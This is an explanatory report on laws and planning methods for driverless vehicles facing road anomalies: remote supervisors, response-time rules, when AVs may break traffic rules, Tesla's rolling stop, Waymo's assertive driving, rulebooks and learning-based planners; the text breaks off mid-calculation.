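Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can remotely switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop and send the supervisor a request to approve a manoeuvre.

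A German robotaxi facing the mattress and a solid line would put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. It would then propose a manoeuvre, such as using the opposite lane to pass, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor must approve the proposal if the data are good enough to assess the situation and approval would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must check any different manoeuvre the supervisor suggests and refuse it if it would put anyone at risk.

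The supervisor's duty to approve is as important as the power to refuse, because it means a cautious company cannot tell its supervisors to reject every unusual request and leave the cars where they are. The Act also leaves the decision to break a rule to someone who, like an officer using discretion, can see the particular road.

But supervisors may get more requests than they can answer, as Waymo's assistants did during San Francisco's blackout. A storm that brought down branches across a German city could have the same effect. A dark traffic light should cause less trouble, because German law already determines who goes first and the car can cross without breaking any rule. Supervisors can also be wrong, as the remote assistant was about the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

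### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets an overall standard rather than approving particular rule-breaking manoeuvres, and leaves much of the detail to a statement of safety principles, which the government must prepare. It must design these principles to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with AVs than without them. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

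British law already applies nearly the same standard to human drivers. A driver commits the offence of careless driving by falling below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts therefore have long experience of deciding what such a driver would do at a blocked lane or a failed traffic light. They can consider local habits and what everyone else at the scene was doing.

To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act does not require perfect compliance. This standard does not let a company choose which rules to break, and an infraction can still lead to an investigation and penalties.

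The comparison with a human driver covers only safety. A careful and competent driver who met a mattress in the road would wait, look and go round it. An AV that stayed put for half an hour would be less competent, but its company could argue that it was no less safe. The principles will guard against that behaviour only if they treat a stationary AV blocking the road as a safety problem. The ambulance delays in San Francisco make a good case for doing so.

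### The United Nations regulations

The UN's vehicle regulations govern which vehicles manufacturers can sell in the countries that apply them, but each country keeps its own traffic law. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while a human driver remains available. These systems must obey the traffic rules of the country they are in.

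The regulation relies on the human driver to handle anomalies. Its examples of an "unplanned event" include roadworks, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. When one occurs, the system prompts the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop. This procedure fully covers the case of the mattress, but a robotaxi can't use it because nobody is in the driver's seat.

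In early 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation covering automated driving systems that do not need a human driver as a fallback. The draft again uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, and relies on a safety case from the manufacturer, audits, tests and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. Like the British Act, it judges a system's overall performance. It gives designers less direct guidance than the German Act on what to do when the only way forward is illegal.

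### Notices of noncompliance in California

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. Earlier versions would have had police cite the manufacturer for an AV's violations, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) show. The version that became law instead has officers issue a notice of noncompliance that identifies the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the date, time and place. The manufacturer must then send the notice to the DMV.

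Unlike a driver's ticket, the notices carry no fine under the statute, although *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes them as traffic citations. According to Land Line, a trucking publication, critics complain that the statute does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one.

The DMV's permit rules partly fill this gap. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, hours or road types, and can require a test driver or support worker in the car. It ordinarily has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways in November. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts it once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

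For a large company, losing part of its territory would cost far more than a traffic fine. But the DMV decides whether a notice leads to a restriction, and a few notices for blocking a junction may have no consequence.

### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to send an order

Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's rules have also required companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach someone equally fast through a two-way voice device. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, and staff must be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

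The legislature approved these duties more than a year before the blackout, but they were not yet in force when dispatchers waited on hold for Waymo. The 30-second limit covers only answering the call, so a company could pick up immediately, take ten minutes to work out how to free the car, and still meet it.

The rules also provide for emergency geofencing, an electronic message ordering AVs to leave or avoid an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars inside the zone must leave, that no others may enter, and that a company that violates the order can have its permit restricted or suspended. The company has two minutes to send the order to its fleet, but the cars may need much longer to comply, especially if the streets are jammed or the lights are out.

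A city also has to prepare before it can use the system. Once an emergency agency notifies a company that it wants to send such messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. An agency that waits until the day of a fire to give notice may therefore be unable to send a geofencing message in time.

In California, when a driverless heavy truck has to detour from its approved route, its remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from first responders, traffic control personnel or traffic control devices. If the truck might exceed a height, length or weight limit on the detour, the company must make sure it can park legally while someone checks the route. The truck may take an alternative route only if safety requires it to keep moving, not to keep a delivery on schedule. The rule leaves decisions about the detour to a human instead of the truck.

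### Penalties for blocking responders from 2028

California companies have had no legal duty to send anyone to a stuck car, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), published by Cal Cities, an association of the state's cities. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026 to create one, but the law and its new penalties do not take effect until 1 July 2028.

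A company will then have to send a local technician when an emergency official asks for one. If its vehicle blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after the request, the company can face a fine of up to $10,000 per vehicle, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000. City attorneys and county counsel can sue, and the money goes to the city or county that brings the case.

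The 30-minute threshold leaves out most of the harm. The robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance for about a minute, and a heart attack patient can die long before half an hour is up. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required an obstructing vehicle to be cleared within five minutes if it could drive, or within 30 if it needed a tow or a visit from staff. The official summary of the enacted law does not include those limits. Instead, the law requires the DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable response times for technicians.

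Other parts of the law deal more directly with the causes of the blackout's delays. Companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). During a fleetwide failure, they will have to tell local authorities immediately where their vehicles are and what state they are in. They will also have to give the DMV quarterly data on obstructions and response times. The DMV will publish summaries, which could provide some of the missing information about how often robotaxis get in the way.

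The law also widens the definition of an emergency official to include public employees who control traffic or enforce parking rules. For commercial AVs with no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, quotes the bill's author as wanting responders to have a direct line to someone who can act, "not a corporate voicemail".

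### Texas, San Francisco and Congress

Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial services and lets the state restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations cover licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. An emergency response plan tells firefighters how to deal with a stopped car, but does not by itself enable the car to move out of their way.

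San Francisco's proposed charge is a fee, although headlines call it a fine. In July 2026, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said she was working on a "cost recovery fee" for when an AV impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting it at the time, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect by the end of the year.

A fee of this kind reimburses the city, so it may be small. If a blocked fire engine costs the city $100 an hour for each of four firefighters, a 15-minute delay comes to $100. That would hardly affect a company's decisions, though the fee might also cover administration and the cost of sending a second engine. Charging for each incident would also improve the city's records, because it would have to document each one. The fire department has 31 internal reports of AV incidents, according to Elias, and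 billing for new incidents would give officers a reason to file more.

No binding federal standard yet covers how AVs should behave around emergency workers. Fischer writes that the road safety regulator has begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards body to develop the first national performance standard for AVs. Kevin Mullin's bill would apply California's 30-second and two-minute limits nationwide, with geofences lasting up to 72 hours and civil penalties for companies that do not comply. The transportation secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. The programme could spread California's rules or displace them, depending on how Congress writes it.

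### Moving the car or improving its decisions

Most of the new duties apply after a vehicle has already made a bad decision.

| Rule | Status | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| California certification that the system obeys traffic law | In force | The vehicle's judgement, before deployment |
| California notices of noncompliance | Since July 2026 | The vehicle's judgement, after a violation |
| California 30-second response | Since July 2026 | How soon someone can start moving the car |
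| California geofencing | Since July 2026 | Whether cars are near the emergency |
| California SB 1246 | From July 2028 | How soon help arrives, and how much remote help is available |
| Texas authorisation and response plans | 2025 law, 2026 regulations | Permission to operate, and how responders handle the car |
| San Francisco fee | Proposed in July 2026 | Who pays for a blockage |

Rules for clearing stopped cars are easier to write and enforce than rules for how cars should react to unusual events. A regulator can time a phone call but would struggle to define a sensible reaction to a man dragging a mattress. These clearance rules are worth having even if the software improves. But a firefighter who uses them has already lost time, and they don't address robotaxis that drive through a scene without stopping.

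Notices of noncompliance come closest to regulating a car's judgement on the spot, and in principle officers can use them against excessive caution too. California forbids drivers to stop on a road and block normal traffic unless the stop is "necessary for safe operation or in compliance with law". An officer could therefore write a notice if a robotaxi stayed behind the mattress while everyone else went round. The company might answer that stopping was the safest thing this car could do because its software could not interpret the scene. Accepting that defence would reward the company for having less capable software, unless the DMV compared the car with a system that worked properly.

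The company could also answer that the only way past was over a solid line. If the car had crossed it, the same officer could have written a notice for that.

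## Should a vehicle break a traffic rule because other drivers do?

If every car ahead of a robotaxi has crossed the solid line to pass a mattress, the robotaxi's designers may be tempted to treat that as permission to cross it too.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a similar problem to 18 AV specialists from universities and industry. Each watched a video of an AV coming up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids the AV to use the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. Several specialists said the AV should cross the line and overtake. The only one who said it should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one who specialised in AV law.

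The researchers asked what would happen next, so many participants never said what the AV ought to do, and some assumed a human would take over the driving. The interviews therefore shouldn't be read as a 17-to-one vote for crossing. They are more useful for the reasons people gave.

### The case for strict legality

If an AV always obeys the law, other people can learn what to expect from it. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that road users should be able to predict what an AV will do at a red light, and that a company may be liable if its car does something else. But people also predict one another from habit, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who follow informal norms are easier to predict. Law and habit usually agree at a red light, but not on a freeway where most people drive 10 miles per hour over the limit. A driver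 coming up from behind there may not expect a car that obeys the limit. Predictability is therefore a reason for an AV to obey a rule strictly only where most people obey it.

Another argument for obeying the rule is democratic. Elected legislators make traffic law, or appoint the officials who do, whereas nobody elected a company's engineers. However, legislators left room for judgement. British law asks drivers for "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and police decide which minor breaches to pursue. A company that uses this room isn't necessarily defying the legislature, but it is guessing what legislators would accept, and it has a commercial interest in faster trips.

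Strictly obeying traffic law also makes it easier to determine who is at fault. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* finds that liability in the Netherlands depends largely on whether a driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. Dutch courts seldom accept a plea of exceptional circumstances. An AV records its own speed and position, so a claimant could easily prove a breach. Obeying the rules is not a complete defence, though. Reed and colleagues point out that a car driving at exactly the speed limit in bad weather may still be driving carelessly.

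A software team that decides to ignore a rule makes that decision for thousands of cars. Any mistake will affect all of them, like the shared fault that stopped robotaxis across Wuhan. Supporters of flexible driving can answer that an update spreads a good decision just as widely, and that engineers can test it in simulation first. But a large fleet also changes how common a habit is. Suppose that 30% of human drivers roll through a certain stop sign, and robotaxis make up a tenth of the traffic. Then 37% of all cars will roll through if the robotaxis always do, and 27% will if the robotaxis always stop. A second company that surveyed local driving would find a stronger or weaker norm depending on the first company's choice.

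### The case for following norms

Obeying a traffic rule sometimes defeats its purpose. Prakken identifies two purposes in Dutch traffic law, safety and efficiency. The Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and it ranks above the detailed rules on matters such as lanes and priority. A driver who blocks the road by following a detailed rule may therefore be breaking a more important one.

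Prakken concludes that the law should guide an AV's behaviour without fully governing it. Social conventions and common sense also count, and sometimes outweigh a legal rule. Prakken's examples include passing a stationary vehicle where the law forbids changing lanes, when nothing is coming the other way, and speeding slightly when the rest of the line of traffic is going a few miles over the limit.

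A car has to know what a rule is for to override it safely. In the cyclist video, the opposite lane is empty, but the description says the AV can see no safe passing zone. Road engineers often paint double lines where a bend or hill hides oncoming traffic, so the line may indicate a hazard that the car's sensors haven't detected. Prakken also doubts that software could apply an exception as vague as "causing danger" or "impeding traffic" unless somebody had specified the circumstances beforehand.

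Supporters of norm-following also say that rigid obedience holds up traffic and causes crashes. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which other vehicles hit AVs from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because of where and when the AVs stopped at intersections. Prakken describes a Google car that California police pulled over for driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it.

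These are better arguments against timid driving than against legal driving. No law required Google to cap its cars at 25 miles per hour in that zone, and the police thought the car was violating the state's rule against impeding traffic. An AV can legally drive at the limit, brake smoothly and set off promptly when its turn comes.

People also expect one another to bend the rules. One specialist whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said human drivers would find it "stupid" for the AV to stay behind the cyclist when the other lane was empty. Others said the cyclist might feel uncomfortable with a car close behind, although the car could solve that by dropping back.

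But people who bend a rule may not want a machine to do the same. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. She doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk either. One of the specialists thought an AV should match the speed of traffic if keeping to the limit would increase the risk, but should obey the rules at a roundabout even if local drivers ignore them.

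### Three reasons for breaking a rule

People on both sides often treat all departures from the law alike. It helps to ask what would go wrong if the car obeyed.

| If the car obeys | Example of a departure | What other drivers' behaviour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may be hurt | Swerving over a line to miss a child | Possible evidence of a hazard |
| The road stays blocked | Crossing a line to pass a mattress | Evidence that the gap is usable and that oncoming drivers expect it |
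| The trip takes a little longer | Rolling through a stop sign | Most of the justification |

The case for breaking a rule is strongest when doing so prevents an injury. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes such situations as exceptional, since a car can be both safe and legal in most ordinary driving. A car should swerve across a lane line to avoid hitting a child, whether or not other drivers have crossed it, provided it doesn't hit somebody else.

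A British consultation suggests that people care why a vehicle breaks a rule. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law for the government, asked whether AVs should ever mount the kerb, and Reed and colleagues analysed the published answers. A majority would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle past, but only about a third would allow it to keep traffic flowing. The consultation drew 178 responses from companies, police forces, charities and others who chose to reply, so it is not a survey of the public.

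Some respondents said that no safety reason could justify speeding, because a driver who needs to speed to finish a manoeuvre should not have started it. This is a good argument against speeding to overtake, but it is less convincing when another driver created the danger, for example by pulling out without looking.

Restoring movement is harder to judge, because the benefit is real but nobody is in immediate danger. The cyclist case shows how it can become a matter of convenience. Suppose the AV would normally travel at 50 kilometres per hour and the cyclist is doing 25. If the double line lasts for 300 metres, staying behind adds about 22 seconds, which is no reason to break the law. If it lasts for 10 kilometres, the delay is 12 minutes, and a long queue may form in which impatient drivers may try to overtake both the AV and the cyclist.

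The answer can also depend on which country the car is in. One specialist told Suryana and colleagues that British drivers may legally overtake a cyclist going slower than 10 miles per hour in this situation. An exception like that lets an AV pass without its designers having to decide whether the law matters.

When breaking a traffic rule saves only a little time, the main defence is that everyone does it. That may show that other drivers are ready for it, but pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk and may never have accepted it.

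### Tesla's rolling stop

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. In October 2020 Tesla added this habit to the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which despite its name required a human driver to supervise it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

- the owner had enabled the feature;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
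- its speed was below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it had detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Owners chose the feature by selecting a driving style called "Assertive", according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles* (2022).

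Tesla agreed to disable the feature in 53,822 vehicles after discussing it with the federal road safety regulator at two meetings in January 2022. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said there had been "no safety issues", because the car only slowed to about 2 miles per hour and carried on if the view was clear. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the regulator pointed to the federal ban on selling vehicles with defects, so it was treating a deliberate and carefully limited feature as a defect.

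Musk had a reasonable argument. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its conditions for rolling through a stop were stricter than those of many human drivers. But the conditions about pedestrians and cyclists depended on the car detecting them. A full stop is most useful when a driver has missed someone, because it gives the driver time to look again and the other person time to get clear. Tesla's software would have skipped the stop when it failed to detect someone. The benefit was also small, since a rolling stop saves only a few seconds.

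The written conditions had the advantage that the regulator could read them and object. A system that learns to drive from recordings of people may pick up the same habit without anyone writing it down. Tesla removed the feature from its code, but a year later it recalled 362,758 vehicles because the software might, among other things, fail to stop completely or follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

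### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's cars used to wait for almost everybody. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, told Bindley that she once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. By late 2025 she found that Waymos got through busy streets as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes came uncomfortably close to other cars.

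Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick thought this was necessary for running a large service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars could now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick defended this by saying that the rules conflict, since drivers must neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic.

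This case of restoring movement is much easier to defend than a rolling stop, because the truck may stay for half an hour and the car can look before it crosses. But some of the driving that people called assertive breaks no rule, such as setting off promptly at a green light. Starting to move as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the front of the car, as one San Francisco man described, may also be legal but still alarming.

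Some of the behaviour Bindley describes had no such defence. In September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn past a sign that prohibited it. They stopped the car but could not write a ticket, because California law at the time let them cite only a human driver for a moving violation. Newsday (2025) reports that the officers told Waymo about what they called a "glitch". A company operator apologised through the car's speaker.

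The U-turn is weak evidence about the new driving style. Waymo promised to look into the incident and didn't say that its cars should make such turns. The software may have missed the sign or given it too little weight. An onlooker can't tell a planned exception from a mistake, and Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. Bindley also reports a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

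A car that is more likely to drive around stopped vehicles also has to recognise when they have stopped for a good reason. The Waymo at the Interstate 280 traffic break did not, although nobody has shown that the more assertive software caused the failure.

### Speed limits

Waymo is much stricter about speed. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, product manager Jacopo Sannazzaro said the cars would not exceed the posted limit "unless in extraordinary circumstances". NBC News' *Waymo says its self-driving taxis will take customers on freeways* reports that they would stay within the limit even when the drivers around them did not. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* adds that the exception covers going a few miles per hour over the limit for safety. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* says the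 policy applies "for now" and could change.

Moran (2025), who teaches urban planning at San José State University, welcomes the policy in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*. Moran says that pedestrians and cyclists feel less anxious around a car that keeps to the limit, and are more likely to survive if it hits them. Speeding contributed to 11,258 deaths in the United States in 2020, almost a third of all road deaths, according to Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023).

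The objection to obeying the speed limit is that a slow car among fast ones is dangerous. The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's Highway Launch*, an opinion piece in an industry newsletter, calls a car doing 65 mph among others doing 75 to 80 a "rolling obstacle" that forces everyone else to brake and change lanes. It cites data linking crashes to differences in speed. Such data can't easily show that obeying the limit causes crashes, because a car that crashed may have been going slowly for another reason, such as braking or turning. Drivers also routinely pass slower trucks, and a robotaxi can stay in the right-hand lane with those trucks.

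Matching the speed of traffic also has drawbacks. A car at 75 miles per hour has a third more energy to lose in a crash than one at 65, and it saves only about 74 seconds over 10 miles. A company could argue that speeding prevented harm if it had good evidence that the difference in speed between its cars and other traffic was causing crashes on a particular road. Without that evidence, it would be speeding for convenience. Some respondents to the British consultation also warned that any tolerance allowed to AVs would become the real speed limit.

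Little new evidence is likely until Waymo ends its nationwide pause in freeway driving.

### Who should decide which exceptions to allow?

Companies make many of these choices themselves. They know their cars' abilities best and can correct a bad decision quickly. But Waymos had already begun crossing double yellow lines when San Franciscans learned about it from a newspaper interview. If companies are to keep this power, they should at least publish each rule they intend their cars to break, under what conditions they may break it, and how often they do. An officer who sees an illegal U-turn could then tell whether it was company policy or a fault. The list would also help other drivers predict what the cars will do.

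Tesla let customers choose, within limits it set. Reed and colleagues oppose a related proposal, a dial that would let passengers decide how far the car protects them at other people's expense. A passenger in a hurry is a poor judge of how much risk a cyclist should accept, and the cyclist cannot know what the passenger chose.

Reed and colleagues want elected governments to decide, and say that developers have asked for clear guidance. They propose an "ethical goal function", which Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) describes as a "mathematical description of society's expectations". The function would score possible actions, and the car would choose the one that scored best. Governments would consult the public, test the function in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. The function could differ between countries.

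The difficulty is that such a function has to weigh the risk of injury against benefits such as saved time. Suppose that crossing a solid line would save 20 people five minutes each, with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone. The function would allow the crossing only if it counted one serious injury as less bad than 100 million minutes of waiting, or about 190 years. Few politicians would want to defend any particular figure. Reed and colleagues would put safety first, but a specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues observed that a car that refused every risk would never move. A government that used such a function would need to publish these weights, along with examples of how they affect what cars do.

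Prakken's proposal is more modest. Government and industry would write standards that turn vague legal terms into specific behaviour. A standard might let an AV cross a solid line at walking pace to pass an object that has blocked the lane for at least a minute, if the AV can see far enough ahead. A cyclist or a city councillor could read that standard and object to it, which they could hardly do with a scoring formula. Companies know the most about the technology and could write the standards to suit themselves, so the regulator should publish drafts and the evidence behind them.

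Local people know things that a national regulator does not, such as whether drivers in their city expect the Pittsburgh left, and they have to live with the result. But a robotaxi may cross several city boundaries in an hour, and a majority of local drivers might vote for a habit that endangers pedestrians. It would be sensible for the regulator to set the exceptions and let cities ask for stricter conditions on particular streets. Cities could do this well only if companies told them where their cars had used each exception.

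Exceptions for convenience don't need a special procedure for AVs. If legislators think a full stop is pointless at an empty junction, they can change the rule for all drivers, as Idaho did for cyclists in 1982. Pedestrians could then object before cars were allowed to roll through.

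## How can a vehicle decide whether to wait, follow or go round?

Even if a regulator lets AVs cross a solid line in some circumstances, the software has to determine whether those circumstances apply. A planner usually generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and then picks one. For an AV behind the mattress, these might include stopping, following the car ahead through the opposite lane, and squeezing past without leaving the lane. Designers have several ways to compare such paths.

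### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. The method turns each rule into a score that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. A car that has to speed, perhaps to avoid a crash, will then do so as briefly as possible.

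A rulebook is a ranking of these rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Some rules may be left unranked against each other, so the general definition is slightly longer. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* that *x* breaks less badly:

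if *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), then *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*) for some *r′* ranked above *r*

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane. A 1 means that the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Ends up blocked | Crosses the lane line | Comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on until blocked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
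| Cross the line with a wider detour | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They rank being blocked as the worst of the three, so the first path comes last. If keeping a safe distance ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line, and a low-ranked rule about path length makes it take the shorter detour. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car keeps to its lane and passes close to the obstacle. At the mattress, somebody is bending down beside the obstacle, so a designer should rank keeping a safe distance above staying in the lane.

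Engineers can start with a rulebook that applies everywhere and add local rules or priorities for each country. They can also use local driving to set details such as the minimum distance, while giving the most important safety rules the highest priority. But if local drivers pass within half a metre of pedestrians, the car could learn to do the same unless a higher-priority rule prevents it.

Ranking still matters in current fleets. Waymo's fix in its 2025 school-bus recall was in effect a new ranking.

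Ranking rules works less well when the car is unsure what will happen. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the chance of injuring someone. If crossing the line carries a one-in-a-billion risk and waiting carries none, the car will wait forever, however long the queue behind it. Designers can avoid this by treating very small differences in risk as ties, but they then have to choose a threshold. Censi and colleagues give an example in which a car crosses a double line to avoid an otherwise certain collision. They note that this assumes nobody is coming from outside the area shown, but a car at a real anomaly can seldom assume that.

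### Giving weight to other people's interests

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome compared with their own. Designers can build the same trade-off into a planner. Dong and colleagues take their definition of socially compliant driving from a 2019 paper by Schwarting and others, whose names are closely associated with this approach. The usual formula expresses the orientation as an angle, *φ*:

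score = cos *φ* × (own benefit) + sin *φ* × (other person's benefit)

At 0° the planner is selfish, at 45° it weighs both people equally, and at 90° it considers only the other person. At a negative angle it is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose a robotaxi would gain 6 by taking a gap beside the mattress, and an oncoming driver would lose 10 by having to brake. At 0° the score for going is 6, so the robotaxi goes. At 45° the score is 0.71 × (6 − 10), or about −2.8, so the robotaxi waits. It switches from going to waiting at about 31°.

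An AV can also estimate other drivers' angles from how they move, and use them to predict who will give way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making* that this is unfair, because a driver may push in for an urgent reason rather than selfishly. Their planner instead measures how often the AV intrudes on space that others have the right to use. In simulation, the planner increased the smallest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and the average speed by 2.5%. But this measure depends on knowing who has the right of way, which is often what people are trying to settle at an anomaly.

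A planner that weighs other people's interests can also be wrong about what they want. Before the recall, Waymo's cars sometimes passed a school bus to get out of its way. Giving more weight to the bus driver's interests would have made this mistake more likely.

### Planning for other drivers' responses

Some planners predict where everyone else will go and then choose a path that fits. This can leave an AV stuck at the mattress, because the software may predict that oncoming drivers will keep coming and never consider that they might slow down if it edged forward. A game-theoretic planner works out a likely response to each move the AV could make:

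choose *a* to maximise *R*<sub>AV</sub>(*a*, *b*\*(*a*))

Here *a* is the AV's move, *b*\*(*a*) is the other driver's best reply to it, and *R*<sub>AV</sub> measures how good the result is for the AV. The software finds *b*\* by assuming the other driver has preferences, such as avoiding a crash and not losing time. If edging forward half a metre would lead an oncoming driver to slow down, the AV can do that and then take its turn.

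The plan fails if the other driver is looking at a phone. An AV should therefore begin with a move it can abandon, and commit only after the other driver has responded.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If five road users each have three options, there are 243 combinations for a single step and about 847 billion for five steps. Planners have to simplify by considering only a few people or a few likely moves. At the mattress, this could leave out the volunteer directing traffic, whose signals determine what all the drivers do.

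Researchers are still some way from developing vehicles that can handle such scenes. Dong and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2024 and found little work on how driving norms and implicit communication differ between cultures. Soni and Fox tested their game-theoretic vehicle with only one pedestrian at a time, and at a very low speed.

### Learning from human drivers

Engineers can also train a model on recordings of people driving, without writing a formula for courtesy. Each recording pairs a situation, *s*, with what the driver did, *a*. Training adjusts the model so that it gives those actions the highest possible probability, which means minimising

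−Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to the driver's action, and the sum covers all the recordings.

This method can learn habits that nobody thought to write down, such as leaving a gap for oncoming cars at a blocked lane, but it can learn bad habits too. If 40 of 100 recorded drivers pass a school bus while it is loading, the model scores best by predicting a 40% chance of passing. Engineers can remove those recordings or penalise the behaviour only if they notice it.

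A model can also learn the wrong behaviour from good drivers. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers go round a stopped van, and the other 10 wait because they can see a child in front of it. If the recordings don't show the child, the model learns only that drivers usually go round.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, such as points for making progress, and to avoid penalties, such as those for crashing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA driving simulator. More than 80% relied on methods that learn which actions earn rewards without learning to predict how the surroundings will change. Guaranteeing safety and transferring what the model has learned to real roads were still open problems. A simulator also contains only the anomalies that people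 have put into it.

Remote assistance gives companies examples of real anomalies. In its March 2026 reply to Senator Markey, Motional said that paths reviewed by its remote assistants can become training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the fall to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. It gave shares and not totals, so part of the fall could come from an increase in other requests, but a drop this large suggests that software can learn to handle many of these obstacles by itself.

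These methods can work together. A learned model might propose several paths, ranked rules could remove the unacceptable ones, and a game-theoretic calculation could predict how people would respond to the rest. The software would still need to weigh the remaining risks against the delay.

### One decision behind a stopped car

Suppose a car has stopped ahead of a robotaxi for no visible reason, and passing it would be lawful. The robotaxi can pass at normal speed, wait, or creep forward while looking for a hazard. The following costs are illustrative.

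| Action | Cost if there is a hazard | Cost if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at speed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Creep | 10 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance of a hazard, the expected costs are:

- passing at speed: 1,000*p*
- waiting: 5
- creeping: 10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

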